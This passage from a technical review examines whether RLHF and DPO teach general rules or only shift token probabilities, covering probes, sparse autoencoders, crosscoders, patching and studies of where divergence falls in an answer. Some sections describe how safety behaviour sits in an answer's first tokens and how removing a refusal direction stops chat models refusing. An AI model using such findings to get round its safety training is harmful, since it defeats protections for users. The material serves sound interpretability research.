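# Does preference-based fine-tuning teach language models general rules or only change word probabilities? The interpretability evidence

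## Preference training, and how to look inside a trained model

Preference-based fine-tuning is a late stage in training a chatbot. Developers start with a language model that already predicts text well. They collect pairs of answers in which people or another model marked one as better, then train the language model to favour answers like the preferred ones. The usual aim is to make the model helpful, honest and harmless. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO).

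Researchers disagree about what this training changes in a model. The model might learn a general principle, such as not helping people hurt each other, and apply it to requests unlike any in the training data. It might only become more likely to open certain answers with "I'm sorry". Or the training might change how often the model uses concepts, such as harm, that it had already learned from ordinary text. Any of these models could do well on a standard safety test. The differences appear when a request is oddly worded or covers a new subject. They should also be detectable through interpretability, the study of the computations that produce a model's output.

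### From hidden states to words

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Almost all current models do this with a transformer, which is a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer's computation as a running sum. Each token enters as a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds another vector to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while feed-forward blocks respond to patterns in the vector and add further vectors. The vector at a given layer and token position is called the hidden state, or activation. GPT-2 medium, a small, old model used in interpretability work, has 24 layers and 1,024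 numbers in each hidden state.

After the last layer comes the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the final hidden state by a token's column gives that token a score, its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p(token) = e^(logit of that token) ÷ sum of e^(logit) over all tokens

Suppose someone asks a model for help with a burglary, and its answer can start with only three tokens: "Sure" with a logit of 3, "Sorry" with 1 and "The" with 0. Softmax converts these logits to probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. If the logit of "Sorry" rises by 2, "Sorry" and "Sure" each have a probability of 49%.

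Training could have produced that rise of 2 in several ways. It might have changed the column for "Sorry" in the unembedding matrix. It might have changed an earlier layer, so that the hidden state carries a stronger signal of crime, to which the column for "Sorry" already responded. Or it might have created a new signal. The probabilities are the same in all of these cases, so we can't tell from this one output which change occurred.

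The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. An answer of 40 tokens, each with a probability of about 37%, has a log-probability of −40.

### How SFT, RLHF and DPO change a model

Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model in the same way on answers written as demonstrations, raising their log-probability without ranking them against other answers.

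RLHF adds human rankings of answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to make InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine yields 36 preference pairs. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number as a score. They built it from the SFT model by replacing the unembedding matrix with an output for this score. An explicit reward model like this therefore works from the same kind of hidden states as the language model it came from, and starts with whatever concepts those states carry.

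To get from rankings to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also take as their starting point. If r is the reward of an answer, then

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. The reward model trains on the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which shrinks as the chosen answer's reward rises relative to the rejected answer's. The loss depends only on this gap, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change it. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so preference data are noisy.

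In the last step of RLHF, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, normally the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model has moved from it. It is the average, over answers the new model writes, of the log of the ratio between the new model's probability for the answer and the reference model's. The number β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or settle on a single high-scoring answer.

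This objective has an exact mathematical solution. The best possible new model multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. At β = 0.1, one extra unit of reward multiplies an answer's weight by e^10, or about 22,000. So the ideal result of RLHF is a reweighting of answers that the reference model could already have written. This does little to settle whether training teaches general rules or only changes word probabilities, because the reward can be any function of the whole answer, including a perfect measure of honesty, and the formula doesn't specify how a real network carries out the reweighting.

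DPO rests on turning that solution round. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward, which comes out as β times the log of the new probability over the old one, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning:

DPO loss = −log σ(β × [change in log-probability of the chosen answer − change in log-probability of the rejected answer])

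Each change is an answer's log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference model, and β times the change acts as an implicit reward. In this example, β is 0.1, and the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −42. At the start of training both changes are 0, so the margin inside the σ is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. After some training, the chosen answer is at −38 and the rejected one at −47. The changes are +2 and −5, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 5) = 0.7, and the loss has fallen to about 0.403. The chosen answer is now roughly 7 times as likely as before, and the rejected one about 1/150 as likely. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer had instead fallen to −41 and the rejected one to −50.

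Training uses the gradient of the loss to adjust the model's parameters, pushing the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The push is strongest on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. In the example, the weight on this push has dropped from 0.5 to 0.33. With β at 0.5, the same changes would give a margin of 3.5 and a weight of only 0.03, so training would have nearly finished with this pair. A larger β therefore keeps a DPO model close to its reference.

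Neither the reward-model loss nor the DPO loss includes the labelers' reasons. If the chosen answer is more honest, shorter, and more polite than the rejected one, the training signal is the same whichever of these qualities the labeler cared about. Any preference for honesty in particular has to come from the pattern across many pairs or from how the network already represents them.

The two methods may also differ in what they teach. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) rate classic RLHF as strong and DPO as weak on prompts unlike the training data. They argue that this is because a separate reward model can learn general preferences and reduce the effect of noisy labels, whereas a DPO model tends to overfit its training pairs. A finding about one method may therefore not hold for the other.

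### What the dispute is about

All preference training changes token probabilities, because a language model outputs nothing else. The claim that it "only changes word probabilities" is therefore true whatever the model learns, even a flawless principle of honesty. The disagreement is about how the probabilities change inside the model and how far the change extends beyond the training examples.

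Much of the argument goes back to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. It holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls a version of this the dominant view of supervised fine-tuning. The usual evidence is that about 1,000 good examples are enough to turn a pretrained model into a decent assistant.

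Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that the hypothesis is vague, since nobody had defined "knowledge" or "formats". They instead measure the length of the shortest program that can bring a model, given its weights, to a certain score on a task. That program is often very short. A program of 4,358 bits, just over half a kilobyte, brought the pretrained Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on a test of grade-school maths problems, where the pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. Post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, further reduced the program length needed for good performance. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score, while for the post-trained version extra length hardly mattered beyond 10,000 bits. Part of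 that drop may come from the post-training data, which included the training data for the same test.

These numbers are good evidence that fine-tuning adds little information, but weaker evidence about what kind of information it adds. "Refuse requests that would help someone hurt another person" is a general rule that takes up about 60 bytes, while a list of stock opening phrases could easily be longer. The rule can be this short because it uses concepts, such as hurting, that the model must already have. The small size is therefore evidence against fine-tuning building a body of new knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the model learned phrases or a use for concepts it already had.

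Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, made the word-level idea testable. They froze every layer of the base version of Llama 2 and trained only a correction to its unembedding matrix, with the output probabilities of Llama 2 Chat as the target. If fine-tuning only changes word probabilities, correcting this last step should be enough to reproduce the chat model's behaviour. It was enough on safety, where the 7-billion-parameter model's harm score fell from 3.84 to 1.00 and its toxicity score from 0.77 to 0.00, both identical to the chat model's. Its maths score rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, about halfway to the chat model's 23.0%. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, the corrected 7B model nearly matched the chat model (66% against 68%), but the 13B one did not (55% against 71%).

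The corrected matrix takes the final hidden state as its input. The same correction that stopped the harmful answers also raised the maths scores, so it cannot have simply made the model refuse everything. The hidden state must therefore have contained information that distinguishes dangerous requests from ordinary ones, and the frozen layers were already producing it. The result fits a model that reuses an existing concept of harm at least as well as one that has only learned phrases. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that the method resembles a probe (a tool described below), and they see no reason why only knowledge that a linear layer can extract should count as superficial. The experiment also compares a base model with a finished chat model, so it cannot separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training.

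Ouyang and colleagues suggested early on that their InstructGPT models generalise the notion of "following instructions". More than 96% of the training data was in English and very little of it concerned code, yet the model could summarise code, answer questions about it and sometimes follow instructions in other languages. They also observed that plain GPT-3 could do the same tasks with more careful prompting. So the abilities were there before fine-tuning, which may have instilled a general tendency to use them.

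Out of all this come three views, which make different predictions.

| View | Paraphrases | New topics | Interventions on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level change: training shifts the probabilities of particular words and surface patterns | The effect weakens or disappears once rewording removes the trained words and patterns | The effect carries over only where the same words or formats recur | Changing a feature for harm or honesty does little; changing features for wording or format, or the output layer, does a lot |
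| Reuse of existing concepts: training changes when and how strongly the model uses concepts from pretraining | The effect survives wherever the reference model already represents both wordings alike | The effect reaches as far as the old concept did, and has the same gaps | The decisive features exist in the reference model, and turning them up or down there imitates the training |
| New general rule: training gives the model a principle that it applies to cases unlike its examples | The effect survives | The effect reaches cases that no single old concept covered | The behaviour depends on something absent from the reference model, and removing it damages the behaviour across topics |

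Paraphrases are the easiest test to run, but they can only provide evidence against word-level change. An effect that survives rewording could equally come from a new rule or from a concept the model already had. Tests on new topics provide limited evidence for a new rule, because a topic missing from the preference data is rarely missing from pretraining. If a model trained on refusals about weapons also refuses requests about poison, the simplest explanation is that its existing concept of danger covered both. To support a new rule, an experiment has to find something in the trained model that the reference model lacks.

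The distinction between reusing an old concept and learning a new rule is the least clear. If training connects two old concepts in a way that pretraining did not, either description could fairly apply. Different views may also hold for different behaviors in the same model. For example, a model's bulleted lists might come from changed word probabilities, while its refusals depend on an old concept of harm.

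Among people who look inside models, the most common view is probably that fine-tuning mostly repurposes existing capabilities. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, concluded that DPO had left a small model's capacity for toxic language in place and taught the model to bypass it. But Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write that conclusive evidence for the general claim "remains elusive". Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, also treats it as open whether RLHF makes models internalise values or just imitate good behaviour. These questions remain open partly because of the instruments used to study them.

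### The methods and their limits

Anyone with a model's weights can record its hidden states, but each one is a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that a reader can't interpret directly. The simplest way to interpret them is with a linear probe. A researcher collects hidden states for two kinds of text, such as toxic and harmless comments, and trains a classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The probe's weights form a direction in the space of hidden states, and text whose hidden state scores high along that direction is classified as toxic. Lee and colleagues trained such a probe on hidden states from GPT-2 medium, using a collection of 561,808 labelled comments, and it classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly.

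A probe can show that a model's hidden state contains some information, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that this is no evidence the model uses it to make predictions. A hidden state holds a great deal that has no effect on the next word. A powerful enough probe may also learn the task by itself, so careful researchers train a second probe on scrambled labels and check that it does much worse. A probe result from a fine-tuned model also means little until somebody has run the same probe on the reference model. Lee and colleagues ran their probe on GPT-2 before any preference training. If they had run it only afterwards, the 94% might have looked like something that DPO had taught.

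Probes find only what the researcher thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get a full inventory. The difficulty they address is that single numbers in a hidden state often respond to several unrelated things, possibly because models store more concepts than they have dimensions. An SAE is a small network that rebuilds each hidden state as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

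hidden state ≈ f₁ × direction 1 + f₂ × direction 2 + … + a constant

Its training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths f, so that only a few of them are nonzero for any given token. The learned directions are the features. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active, or by having a language model do this.

Both steps are fallible. In work that Ferrando and colleagues survey, the rebuilding left an error of between 1% and 15% of the variance, which disturbed the model's predictions far more than random noise did. The names are interpretations. A feature that is active on passages about honesty might respond to the concept or to words such as "honestly" and "truth", and that difference is what is in dispute. Telling the two apart requires testing the feature on texts that have the concept without the words, and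 on texts that have the words without the concept.

A crosscoder extends the method to two models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it at the AI company Anthropic, in a note that they asked readers to treat as preliminary. The base model and the fine-tuned model process the same text, and one common set of feature strengths has to rebuild the hidden states of both. Each feature, however, has a separate direction for each model. If the direction has almost no length in the base model and a good deal in the chat model, the feature looks like a product of fine-tuning. Researchers put this on a scale:

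½ × (1 + (length in chat model − length in base model) ÷ the larger of the two)

A value of 1 means only the chat model has the feature, 0 means only the base model has it, and values around 0.5 mean both models have it.

This would directly test reuse against new rules if the lengths were reliable, but Minder and colleagues found two ways in which the original version makes old features look new. Its penalty increases with length, so when a concept is merely weaker in the base model, training can shrink the base direction to zero even though the concept is there. The base model may also express the same concept through a combination of other features, which incurs the same penalty. To catch such cases, they measure how much of the base model's hidden states a supposedly new feature can still account for. Another version, which drops the penalty and keeps only the most active features in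 each batch of text, largely avoids both problems.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, argue that the standard crosscoder also has a bias in the opposite direction, favouring shared features because its loss rewards reconstructing both models together. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, their crosscoders consistently learned concepts exclusive to one model later than shared ones. Reserving part of the dictionary for each model recovered more of the exclusive concepts, but usually produced more false positives. Exclusive features are also often hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that they tend to be active on a lot of text and to mix several meanings.

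Because crosscoders are biased toward finding shared features, the finding that base and chat models share most of their features is weaker evidence of reuse than it seems. A chat-only feature is equally weak evidence of a new rule until the known artefacts have been ruled out. A crosscoder also compares what the two models represent at only one point in the computation, and does not show how later layers use those representations. Training could therefore combine existing features into a new rule without adding any features to the crosscoder's dictionary.

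Probes and dictionaries only observe a model, so researchers intervene on its activations to find out what causes its behavior. In activation patching, they run the model on one text, save an activation, and insert it at the same place while the model processes another text. In an example from the primer by Ferrando and colleagues, patching one feed-forward output changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France", so that output must carry the information that decides between them. Researchers can also patch activations between a reference model and the model fine-tuned from it. If moving one layer's activations from the chat model into the base model makes the base model refuse, then the difference that causes the refusals has arisen by that layer.

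Patching gives the field its best evidence about causes, but it has complications. A transplanted activation may put the model in a state that no real text would produce. Other components sometimes compensate for the change, which makes an important component look unimportant. A whole hidden state also encodes wording and topic as well as any concept of harm, so a successful transplant shows where the cause is but not which of these it is. Narrower versions transplant only a single direction and leave the rest of the hidden state unchanged.

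Steering is a blunter method, in which the researcher picks a direction from a probe, an SAE or the difference between two averages, and adds a multiple of it to the hidden state while the model generates text. In work that the same primer describes, Arditi and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Removing the resulting direction from chat models stopped them from refusing many different requests, which is good evidence that refusals in those models depend on something more general than a list of trigger words.

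Adding a direction can show that it produces a behaviour, but not that training made use of it. A large enough addition will change almost any model's output, and a direction for apologetic wording could increase refusals just as a direction for harm could. Removing a direction gives stronger evidence, provided that the rest of the model's behaviour stays intact. To test whether training reused an existing direction, the experiment must also include the reference model. If adding the direction makes the reference model refuse dangerous requests, and only those, the direction must have been usable before preference training began. If it works only in the trained model, training may have created the direction, or may have changed the later layers to respond to one that already existed.

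## Where in an answer the word probabilities change

Much of the word-level view's popularity comes from a simple comparison. Researchers give the same text to a base model, which has only been pretrained, and to the chatbot developers made from it, then measure how much their predictions differ at each token. In most chatbots, the predictions differ at few tokens, and these cluster at the start of the answer.

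### Sorting tokens by their old rank

These comparisons began as a test of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which at first rested on one experiment. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on just 1,000 examples, three quarters of them from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, with no preference training. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated the model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. Only 13 of the training examples involved toxic or malicious requests, but the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. It did worse when the malicious intent was implicit.

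This is only indirect evidence for the hypothesis, which may also apply more to style than to ability. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, a 2024 reply, found that improvements in style and formatting levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, went looking for direct evidence. They had an aligned model (one that has been through SFT, and sometimes RLHF too) answer a question by always picking its most probable token. Then they went through the answer position by position. At each one they gave the base model the question plus the aligned model's answer so far, and looked up where the aligned model's next token stood in the base model's ranking. There were three categories:

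- unshifted, if the base model also ranked the token first;
- marginal, if it ranked the token second or third;
- shifted, if it ranked the token fourth or lower.

Over 1,000 examples with Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. The reported shifted share across three pairs of models was 5% to 7%. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "Hello", "However", "Here" and "Remember", along with words of caution and refusal such as "sorry" and "cannot". Factual content was mostly unshifted. In an answer about a dog breed, for example, the base model's top choices already included "Chihuahua" and the animal's size and weight. The difference between the models also shrank as the answer went on. Soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's choice ranked on average within the base model's top five.

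Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without further training. They gave base models a fixed prompt containing instructions and three example answers in a chatbot's style. On their own evaluation, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-Chat.

"Unshifted" doesn't mean that the base model would have produced the answer by itself, though, because at every position it continues text that the aligned model wrote. Lin and colleagues note that untuned models often repeat the question or make up new ones. The sorting also misses some changes in probability. Because it depends on rank, a token that goes from 40% to 99% can count as unshifted.

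### The curve of divergence

A finer measure uses all the probabilities at a position instead of one token's rank. It is the KL divergence from the previous section, applied to a single next token:

KL at position k = sum over all tokens of p_aligned × log(p_aligned ÷ p_base)

Both probabilities are for the token that follows the prompt and the first k − 1 tokens of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared these probabilities between the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They used 330 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer that another model had written. For both pairs, the probabilities differ far more over the first few tokens than at later ones, where the chat model's predictions stay close to the base model's.

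They conclude that safety training uses most of its KL "budget" on the opening of an answer. Strictly, the curve can't show this. A chat model almost never writes these harmful answers itself, so they hardly count towards the KL penalty in RLHF. The curve also compares the chat model with the base model, not with the reference model used in the penalty.

The researchers' other measurements show why the opening matters. On the same harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma chat model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. When the researchers started the base Llama model's answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal, so it needed only the first words.

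Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found something similar outside safety. They measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step (e raised to the average entropy per token). Alignment reduced it by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and sometimes from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. Starting the base model's answer with a short opening in a chatbot's style narrowed its choices in much the same way. The experiments also suggest that the narrowing over the course of an answer is mostly a general property of models that condition on their own output, separate from alignment.

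Changes are concentrated at the start of an answer partly because of the arithmetic of training. When a training step raises the log-probability of a target token, it pushes up that token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.97 if "Sorry" has a probability of 3%, but only 0.05 if "help" already has a probability of 95% after "Sorry, but I can't". DPO multiplies the push on every token in an answer by the preference pair's weight, so the proportions within the answer stay the same. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) uses this kind of reasoning to prove that if a base model reliably continues an answer in the way it began, SFT and DPO mainly change the early tokens, and the later ones stay close to the base model as training continues.

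So a model that had learned a perfect principle of harmlessness would also show most of its changes at the start of its own refusals. The curve from Qi, Panda and colleagues is harder to reconcile with such a principle, because it was measured on harmful answers. If the model applied a rule at every token, its predictions should stay far from the base model's throughout the harmful answer. The result therefore counts against such a rule, but it is compatible with a general judgement made once, at the start of the answer.

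### Which changes come from preference training

Neither of the two best-known comparisons separates preference training from SFT. Qi, Panda and colleagues compared base models with finished chat models. Lin and colleagues' main comparison included three aligned models, but only Llama 2 Chat had gone through RLHF. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct had only SFT, yet had similar shares of shifted tokens and many of the same shifted words. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the sorting on a model trained with SFT alone and found 78.9% of positions unshifted and 5.5% shifted, close to the 2023 figures, so preference data evidently isn't needed to produce this pattern.

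Isolating the effect of preference training requires a comparison with the SFT model. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared a Llama 3 model trained by several rounds of DPO with its own SFT checkpoint on 1,000 instructions. The divergence was again high in the early tokens and fell as the answer continued. In a second experiment, the DPO model wrote the beginning of each answer and the SFT model wrote the rest. For the same total divergence, these hybrid answers got better scores from a reward model than answers produced by blending the two models at every token. Much of what DPO had added, as measured by that reward model, was in the openings.

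The preference data may be part of the reason. When the same team cut every answer in a preference dataset to its first 40%, a reward model trained on the shortened answers scored 76.4% on a standard test, against 75.9% with full answers. With only the first quarter, it scored 69.9%. The effect also appeared with answers written by people. But 40% of an answer of several hundred tokens is still enough text to tell whether the writer understood the question. Results also varied by category. In the 40% condition, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 81% to 70% and accuracy on reasoning rose from 70% to 81%, although the overall score barely changed. Early text can be enough to judge an answer, whether the reward model relies on wording or substance.

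How far into an answer the changes reach also depends on how developers run DPO. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared how strongly standard DPO and a version that presents the training data in stages suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Between token positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version.

Other stage-by-stage studies measure how much the model's choices narrow, regardless of position in the answer. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), average entropy per token fell from 1.175 in the base Mistral-7B to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, so DPO accounted for about 70% of the total drop. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that the split varied between models. SFT cut the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5% in OLMo-2 7B, whereas SFT cut it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6% in OLMo-2 13B. SFT therefore does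 not always narrow the model's choices more than preference training does.

### Reasoning models

Developers now train many models to reason at length by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly in maths and code. The reward depends on whether the solution is correct, not on anyone's preference, so these models aren't direct evidence of what preference data teaches. But they are a good test of whether a small number of changed tokens means a model has learned little.

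Reinforcement learning shifts word probabilities at very few positions in an answer. In *The Imitation Game*, 95.1% of positions were unshifted after reinforcement learning and 0.2% were shifted. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared four pairs of models on maths problems. The trained model preferred a different token from the base model at about 1% to 4% of positions, and its choice was outside the base model's top five at most 0.12% of the time. The two models disagreed where the base model was already uncertain about the next token, with entropy 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere.

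Akgül and colleagues also replaced the base model's token with the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed, and this reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. That result was nearly guaranteed, because using the trained model's choice at every disagreement produces the text it would have written anyway. The Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, ran a more informative test that limited the number of swaps. On problems from the AIME, a maths competition, swapping an average of 38 tokens per answer, under 4% of the total, raised a base model's accuracy from 8% to 25%, matching the trained model. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into the trained model's answers lowered accuracy back to 8%, though most of those tokens looked reasonable to a human reader.

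The Qwen team's data also count against the crudest form of the word-level view, that training makes certain words more likely everywhere. "The" was among the most common tokens where divergence was high, but divergence was low at the great majority of its occurrences, so training had changed its probability in particular contexts. Divergence was again highest near the start of answers, with a smaller rise at the end, but individual answers had peaks throughout.

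A controlled experiment in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) bears most directly on whether changing few tokens implies shallow learning. The researchers trained one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same maths problems either by SFT on a larger model's solutions or by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. On a test of following instructions, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.283 after SFT and 0.019 after reinforcement learning. In one maths answer, SFT changed the rank of 390 tokens, while reinforcement learning changed the rank of 15. Yet the reinforcement learning model generalised more widely. Its average on four benchmarks unrelated to reasoning rose from 45.7 to 53.2, while the SFT model's fell to 29.0. Part of the difference in token changes arose because the SFT model copied another model's writing style,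 which would shift many tokens whatever else it learned. Even so, the number of changed tokens was a poor guide to how widely each model generalised.

In reasoning models with safety training, the changes can also come much later in an answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses the conversation in writing before deciding whether to help. Its divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked around the token that states the decision, and then faded. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) found low or steadily declining divergence in two earlier safety-trained reasoning models, STAR-1 and SafeChain, and higher divergence throughout the reasoning in its own model. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that divergence stays high throughout answers to safety prompts and is very low on general prompts.

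The last two papers interpret lasting divergence as a sign of deep alignment, but it could equally come from a model that has learned a new style of writing about safety and keeps using it for a thousand tokens. The *ShallowDefend* result suggests a simpler explanation for all these curves, that the probabilities change most around the point where the direction of the answer is set, which in an ordinary chatbot is the first few words.

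### One pattern from two causes

Suppose a base model can open its answer to "How do I break into a house?" with one of four tokens: "Sure" with a logit of 4, "Here" with 3, "To" with 2 and "Sorry" with 1. "Sorry" then has a probability of 3%. If an answer does start with "Sorry", the base model already continues it as a polite refusal, so training doesn't need to change the probabilities of later tokens.

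Two developers train copies of this model. In model A, training adds 5 to the logit of "Sorry" whenever the prompt contains the words "break into". In model B, training adds 5 times the strength of a harm feature that the base model already had, and on this prompt the strength is 1. Both models open with "Sorry" 83% of the time. In a 40-token refusal, both have one shifted token, the first, with a KL divergence of 2.41 at that position and zero at the other 39. A third model that had learned a new general rule could also match these numbers.

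Models A and B respond differently to other prompts. When asked "How do I break into the music industry?", model A opens with "Sorry" 83% of the time, while model B returns to 3% because its harm feature is inactive. When the prompt asks for the quietest way into a neighbour's house while the owners are on holiday, model B opens with "Sorry" and model A almost never does. A researcher who tested only burglary prompts containing "break into" could not tell the models apart, however precisely they measured the probabilities.

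Results from real models are consistent with both kinds of cause. Chen and colleagues got a chat model's safety scores by correcting only the output matrix, while Akgül and colleagues matched the accuracy of reasoning models by training small additions to the attention layers, without changing the output matrix. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a linear probe could detect harmfulness deep into an answer, from hidden states at the special tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn. The signal was much weaker at the tokens of the answer itself, so a researcher who looked only there could have missed it. A model may therefore still represent the harm late in a harmful answer, even where the divergence is low.

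## The argument that DPO only pushes towards preferred words

Output probabilities alone can't show whether a model has learned a phrase or started using a concept it already had. In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) instead start from the training loss and work out what kind of change it can produce. They conclude that DPO teaches a model "how to behave, not what to believe".

According to this argument, DPO adds almost the same vector to the model's hidden states whatever the prompt, mainly in the last layers, and doesn't change the model's concepts. Taken literally, this is the strictest form of the view that fine-tuning only changes word probabilities. A fixed vector added to the final hidden state changes each token's logit by a fixed amount. For example, if it adds 2 to the logit of "Sorry" on a request about burglary, it also adds 2 on a request for a cake recipe.

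Raina and colleagues also point out that chat models often fail on disguised or adversarial prompts, and take this as a sign that the models haven't internalised any values. But a model that reuses an existing concept of harm would also fail wherever that concept has gaps. The failures therefore don't show which explanation is right, and the argument depends on a derivation and on measurements from Llama-2-7B.

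### The derivation for one token

Suppose that both answers in a preference pair are one token long, with "Sorry" chosen and "Sure" rejected. Each token's logit is the dot product of the final hidden state h with that token's column w in the unembedding matrix. Both tokens follow the same prompt, so they have the same softmax denominator, which cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from the other:

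log p(Sorry) − log p(Sure) = h · (w_Sorry − w_Sure)

Putting this into the DPO loss and differentiating with respect to h gives

gradient = −β × σ(−margin) × (w_Sorry − w_Sure)

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes h along the difference between the two word vectors. The factors in front affect only the strength of the push. This result is exact. Raina and colleagues illustrate it by computing the gradient at a grid of points around one hidden state. All the arrows point essentially the same way, as they must, because the direction does not depend on h.

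However, the direction depends on the pair. A pair that prefers "Paris" to "Lyon" pushes along a different vector from one that prefers "Sorry" to "Sure". Raina and colleagues expect the vectors in real preference data to cluster around a few qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but that is a claim about the data and doesn't follow from the loss.

The derivation also applies beyond shallow learning. If the word vectors stay fixed, any training method that makes a model favour "Sorry" over "Sure" must move its last hidden state further along w_Sorry − w_Sure, even if the model has learned a flawless principle of harmlessness. The formula describes how a transformer turns its last hidden state into words, not how the earlier layers produced that state.

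### Why it fails for whole answers

Real answers are much longer than one token. Suppose the chosen answer is "I can't help with burglary" and the rejected one is "I can help with burglary", with each word as one token. After "I", the model has the same hidden state in both cases, and the one-token formula applies to "can't" and "can". From then on the contexts differ. The word "help" follows "I can't" in one answer and "I can" in the other, so the hidden states differ and the softmax denominators no longer cancel. At each later position in the chosen answer, the push on the hidden state is

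β × σ(−margin) × (w of the actual token − average w of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities)

In the rejected answer, the push has the same form but the opposite sign. Each position therefore has its own direction. Two 40-token answers that differ from the first token onwards involve 79 hidden states and up to 79 directions. *D-STEER* gets a single direction by treating a whole answer as if it had one output vector.

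Training also can't move a hidden state directly. It adjusts the weights throughout the network, and the hidden states change as a result. For a small step of plain gradient descent on one training position, the effect on a new prompt is roughly

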